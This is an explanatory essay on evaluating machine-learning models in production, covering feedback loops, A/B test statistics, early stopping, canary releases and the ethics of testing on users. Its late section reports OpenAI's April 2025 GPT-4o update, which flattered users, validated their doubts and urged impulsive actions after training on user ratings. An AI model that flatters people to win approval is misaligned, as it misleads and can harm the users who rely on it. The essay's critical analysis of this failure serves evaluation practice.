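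Researchers call it performative prediction when a model's predictions influence the outcomes it is trying to predict. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica Hullman (2021) asks when it is worth a developer's effort to estimate how people will react to a forecast. She notes that a paper by Perdomo and colleagues comes close to this question but doesn't address it.

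In his chapter on fairness, Kästner describes a more harmful loop. A model predicts where crime will happen, and the police send more officers there. They find more crime because they are looking harder, and their records become training data for the next model.

This can badly mislead an evaluation. Suppose two districts, A and B, each have 100 offences a month, and the police record offences in proportion to the time they spend in each district. Out of habit, they spend 60 percent of their time in A, so they record 60 offences there and 40 in B. A model trained on these records predicts that 60 percent of crime will occur in A. The police divide their time accordingly, and next month 60 percent of recorded crime is again in A. The prediction matches the production data exactly every month, although A's true share is 50 percent.

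In this version the original bias persists without growing. Kästner expects it to grow, and it does if the police concentrate on the district with the higher prediction. For example, if they divide their time in proportion to the squares of the predicted shares, district A's share of recorded crime rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after one round and 84 percent after two.

These cases show a limit to his description of production data as "unseen and representative" test data. When a model directs police patrols, its predictions help determine which offences the police record. The new crime records are therefore not independent of the model, even though they are unseen and represent what the police now record. Agreement between the model's predictions and those records is very weak evidence that the model is right.

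### The flywheel

Kästner describes the feedback loop that companies often want, the machine-learning "flywheel": a better product attracts more users, more users produce more data, and more data lead to better models, which improve the product. Companies can also use the telemetry that measures one model to train the next.

Whether the next model is better depends on what users' reactions reveal. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 meeting summaries were wrong and users corrected 80 of them. Even if every correction was right, 120 summaries still contain errors that users overlooked or didn't bother to fix. If the company treats all 1,000 as correct and trains on them, the next model could learn to make more of these errors, and the correction rate would fall.

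The flywheel can also make a model worse for some users or situations. One of Kästner's examples is a smartwatch that detects falls in elderly people. After several false alarms in the garden, wearers may take the watch off when they go outside. The company then gets less data about gardening, the next model produces more false alarms during gardening, and more people stop wearing the watch. Wearers who are embarrassed by a real fall may also tell the watch that they didn't fall, so the company records a correct detection as a mistake.

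One remedy is to keep some data that no model has influenced. A practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues described tagging the part of a website's traffic that no model serves and using only this part for retraining. The same data could serve for evaluation, provided the company picks the traffic at random. The police could likewise send some patrols to randomly chosen places. However, website users who aren't served by the model go without whatever benefit it offers. This approach doesn't work for the ticket prices, because all travellers pay fares from the same market. Hiding the forecast from some of them would not show what the fare would have been without it.

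## A/B tests and gradual releases, and what they optimise

A correction rate can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new editor or a holiday week, so watching it over time can't show whether a new model is better. An A/B test can show this because it compares two groups of users over the same period who differ only in the version they get.

### The parts of an A/B test

Kästner lists three requirements for an A/B test. The first is at least two variants of the product, such as two prompts for writing meeting minutes. Programmers often put both variants in one program behind a feature flag, a yes-or-no setting that decides which code runs for a given user.

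The team also needs a rule that assigns users to variants randomly, so that the most active users don't all land in one group, and consistently, so that nobody gets a different version each time the page reloads. A hash function does both by turning each user ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. Kästner's example divides this number by 100 and gives the new version to users whose remainder is below 10, which is about 10 percent of them. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes how teams at Microsoft combine the hash with a seed, a value that reshuffles the users, and try a couple of hundred seeds to find one for which the groups behaved alike before the experiment.

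Assigning users to versions individually is awkward for meeting minutes, because everyone in a meeting may read and edit the same summary. When one user's version affects another user, Microsoft recommends assigning whole clusters of connected users. The video-call company could assign whole customer organisations.

Finally, the telemetry must record which group each event came from, so the team can compute the correction rate separately for each model. But if both versions share a component that keeps learning from users, the old version will also learn from the new version's users. Microsoft warns that this makes the control group look better than it should, so the team underestimates the improvement.

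Kästner illustrates A/B testing with an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which he takes from Kohavi and colleagues. Somebody suggested putting more text in ad links, and according to *Testing in Production*, the idea sat in a backlog for over six months. Within two hours of the test starting, unusually high revenue triggered an alarm, which usually means there is a bug such as double billing. But the increase was real and came to 12 percent, or $100 million a year, with no decline in the measures of user experience.

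Kästner concludes that developers are poor at predicting what will influence users. The case supports that conclusion, but its result was not typical, since it was one of thousands of experiments that year and only a few had strong results.

### Telling a difference from chance

In Kästner's worked example, 15 percent of the 2,158 users with the old summary model correct their minutes, while only 10 percent of the 20 users with the new model do. This looks like an improvement of a third, but 10 percent of 20 is two people. If the new model changed nothing and each of the 20 still had a 15 percent chance of making a correction, two or fewer would do so about 40 percent of the time:

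0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ + 190 × 0.15² × 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.23 ≈ 0.40

The result is also compatible with a much worse model, because the exact 95 percent confidence interval for two out of 20 is about 1 to 32 percent.

The company would need about 680 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 15 to 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 15 to 14 percent would take about 19,400 in each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Kästner points out that large services can reach such numbers with 0.5 percent of their users, whereas a psychologist is lucky to get a few hundred participants.

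Kästner reports that many practitioners run an experiment for at least a week, because people behave differently on weekends and may correct many summaries at first only because the feature is new. Leaving out people whom the change can't affect also helps. When Bing first tested a weather answer, the team found no effect, because most users in the test never searched for the weather. The team solved this by logging the searches in both groups that triggered the answer or would have, and comparing only the users who made them.

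### Stopping when the result looks good

Kästner writes that, in practice, most people who run A/B tests develop some intuition about group sizes and run an experiment "until they see statistically significant results". He does not warn against this habit, but it is a serious mistake with an ordinary significance test.

With a 5 percent threshold, a single test at a fixed sample size will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if the versions are equally good. The measured difference fluctuates randomly as data come in, so each look is another chance for it to cross the threshold. A team that stops at the first significant result won't see it fall back below the threshold. With two evenly spaced looks, the risk of a false result is already about 8 percent.

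In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated checking the results many more times. They studied survey experiments, which, like A/B tests, compare randomly assigned conditions. They simulated data with no real effect and tested it after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. An ordinary test reported an effect at some point in about 35 percent of runs.

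Real experiments show the same pattern, although their true effects are unknown. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation (2025)* applied several stopping rules to 345 experiments. Under a simple early-stopping rule, 78 changes would have launched, 50 of which were neutral in the full experiments. Some of those 50 may have had benefits too small for the full experiments to detect.

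Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the results, and one kind lets a team look whenever it likes. It keeps a running score of the evidence. If there is no real difference, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So if the team declares a difference only when the score reaches 20, the risk of a false positive stays at or below 5 percent, however often the team looks. In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, a test of this kind kept false positives under 5 percent.

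Tests that stay valid however often a team checks the results need more data. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe one such method at Adobe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. It needs two to three times the sample of an ordinary test to have the same chance of finding an effect of the planned size. In 15 percent of 2,089 real A/B tests, an ordinary test with repeated looks gave a significant result and the anytime-valid test did not. Those cases will include false positives as well as real effects that the anytime-valid test missed.

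A team with a deadline can do better by planning when to check the results, since it need not guard against checks it will never make. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied such a plan to about 2,000 experiments at Meta, with daily checks from the fifth day. It shortened the average test from 14 days to about 8, at a target false-positive rate of 10 percent. The plan also stops tests that are unlikely to succeed. If a team ignores that signal and continues the test, a false positive can still occur, and the false-positive guarantee no longer holds.

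The savings from stopping a test early vary a lot between experiments. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, Ho and Thomas (2026) report a median saving of 45.5 percent of the planned sample over 46 experiments at the software company Atlassian, but one experiment used 3.4 times its planned sample. Thirty-eight of the 46 stopped because a worthwhile improvement looked unlikely. Stopping early for success also tends to exaggerate the effect. In one of their simulations, a true gain of 10 percent typically looked like 11.4 percent at stopping, before correction.

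A team cannot use any of these methods to learn whether users will still like the feature next month. A sequential test that stops on day two may correctly detect a difference that exists only because the feature is new.

### Releasing a change in stages

A canary release uses the same flags, groups and telemetry as an A/B test, but the company has already decided that it wants the change and is looking for reasons to withdraw it. In Kästner's typical schedule, the release goes first to the company's own staff, beta users and under 1 percent of ordinary users, then to 5 percent, 20 percent and finally everybody. It moves to the next stage if telemetry shows that the new version performs similarly to the old one or better. If the new version performs worse, the company returns everyone to the old one. Software can run the whole process, which Kästner prefers to relying on a tired engineer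 to find the right script at night.

Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how much a gradual release limits the damage. If a faulty version fails on 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. The fault can therefore go unnoticed in the overall error rate, so the team has to measure each version separately and compare them. Google advises against comparing the whole system before and after a release, because results can differ between a Sunday and a Monday even if the software hasn't changed.

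The word "similarly" weakens the rollback rule, because a small canary can look similar to the old version simply for lack of data. Suppose a firm has 20,000 users and its new model raises the share who correct their minutes from 15 to 20 percent. When 1 percent of users (200 people) have the new model, a test at the 5 percent significance level would miss this decline in quality about half the time. When 5 percent (1,000 people) have it, the test would catch the decline about 98 percent of the time. Google therefore recommends judging the first, small stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leaving subtler measures to later stages.

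In shadow execution, the new model processes the same meetings as the old one, but users see only the old model's minutes. The company can check the new model's speed and stability, count how often the two models disagree, and pay people to label the disagreements. It can't observe how users would react to the new minutes, so it can't measure the correction rate or the effect on subscriptions. Running both models also roughly doubles the computing work for the feature. Shadow execution suits changes where a single mistake could be dangerous, such as new software for a self-driving car, and is a sensible step before a canary release.

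In a blue/green deployment, the company keeps the old and new versions ready and switches all traffic at once. This avoids serving both versions at the same time but exposes every user to any fault in the new one. In a chaos experiment, the company deliberately causes a fault, such as by making a model slower or less accurate, to test whether its monitoring detects the fault.

### Faults too rare to see

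Kästner expects a canary release to catch the worst problems very early. This holds for severe problems that are common, but rare ones can go unnoticed. If one summary in 10,000 reverses a decision, recording an approval where the meeting refused, the chance that 5,000 summaries contain no such error is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. A 95 percent chance of at least one error would require about 30,000 summaries. If readers report only one such error in ten, a 95 percent chance of at least one report would require about 300,000. After full release, a company that produces two million summaries a week would have about 200 of these errors in them.

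Even if a canary release includes two or three of these cases, they won't noticeably change the average correction rate. Somebody has to look for the fault specifically, either with offline tests built around refusals and negations or with an automatic check on each summary. Kästner advises exposing as few users as necessary, which limits harm but also makes rare faults less likely to appear. For severe, rare harms, developers therefore have to do offline much of the testing that he otherwise assigns to production.

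### Experiments select what they measure

Better statistics don't help when a team measures the wrong thing. If a new model's mistakes are merely more plausible, so that users correct fewer of them, an A/B test with a million users would show almost beyond doubt that the correction rate fell. Randomisation establishes that the new model caused the fall, but not whether the model makes fewer mistakes or users notice fewer of them.

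Kästner warns that a company that repeatedly runs A/B tests will keep whichever variants raise its chosen measure, such as clicks on advertisements, including some that raise it by exploiting human weaknesses. He writes that social-media recommendation systems built to maximise engagement are known to promote content that causes outrage and polarisation, and that A/B tests will favour addictive designs such as infinite scrolling. This can happen without anyone in the company intending it, because outraged people click more and the company keeps what gets clicks.

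Kästner proposes that experiments use varied outcome measures, including some that reflect users' own goals. For the minutes, the company might ask participants two weeks later whether the summary matched what they had agreed. Microsoft similarly computes a core set of measures for every experiment, whatever the feature, including user satisfaction and "guardrails", which are measures that a change should not make worse. Kästner also wants small treatment groups and quick rollbacks. These limit harm during the test but do nothing about a harmful variant that wins, because the company then gives it to everyone. The ethics and safety reviews he suggests are more relevant to that problem, since a reviewer can object to a change even when its numbers are good.

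### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case at OpenAI in April 2025 shows how hard it can be to act on such an objection. The example is not from Kästner, whose book came out earlier that month. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

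OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had shown before the release:

- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations for deployment tracked sycophancy.
- A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI judges these tests by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
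- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It monitored the release over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The offline results support Kästner's main argument, since good scores did not show how the model would behave with its users. But the A/B test also failed, in the way he warns about. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. A slower canary release judged by the same measures would probably have passed every stage.

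The update's training made the A/B test an even weaker check. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI therefore used ratings in both training and evaluating the model, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more useful could do well in both. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

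The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. OpenAI largely agrees, and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Judging the testers' concerns was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to say how much weight a vague unease deserves. A specific test for sycophancy is a more dependable remedy, although it only covers a fault the company now knows about.

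### Whether users should have a say

OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to an "alpha" phase before certain releases. By contrast, Kästner notes that companies running A/B tests seldom ask for consent, at most mention experiments in vague privacy policies, and rarely let people opt out. No government oversees these companies in the way that research ethics rules govern academics. He calls the ethics of A/B testing "debated" but says the practice is very common. His lecture's reading list includes critics of A/B testing.

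The best defence of testing without consent is that companies routinely change their products without asking anyone. If a company may give a new summary model to all its users, it seems odd to forbid it from trying the model on 1 percent of them first, which would harm fewer people if the model is bad. Asking for consent can also bias the results, because volunteers may differ from other users, and people who know about an experiment may behave differently.

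This defence covers only changes that the company believes might be improvements. It does not cover Booking.com's deliberately slowed pages, which gave some visitors worse service purely so that the company could learn from the results. The defence is also weak where a mistake could do serious harm, as with a chatbot that people consult about their health.

Kästner recommends following the Belmont Report, the American document on the ethics of research with human subjects, even where no law requires it. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. He doesn't say whether respect for persons would require consent to each experiment, though the dispute is largely about that. A company could ask users once whether they are willing to take part in experiments, then split those who agree into two groups at random. Comparing the groups would still be sound, but the results would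 describe only the people who agreed. For meeting minutes, the company would still not have asked the guests on a call, who never signed up for the product but whose words end up in the summary.
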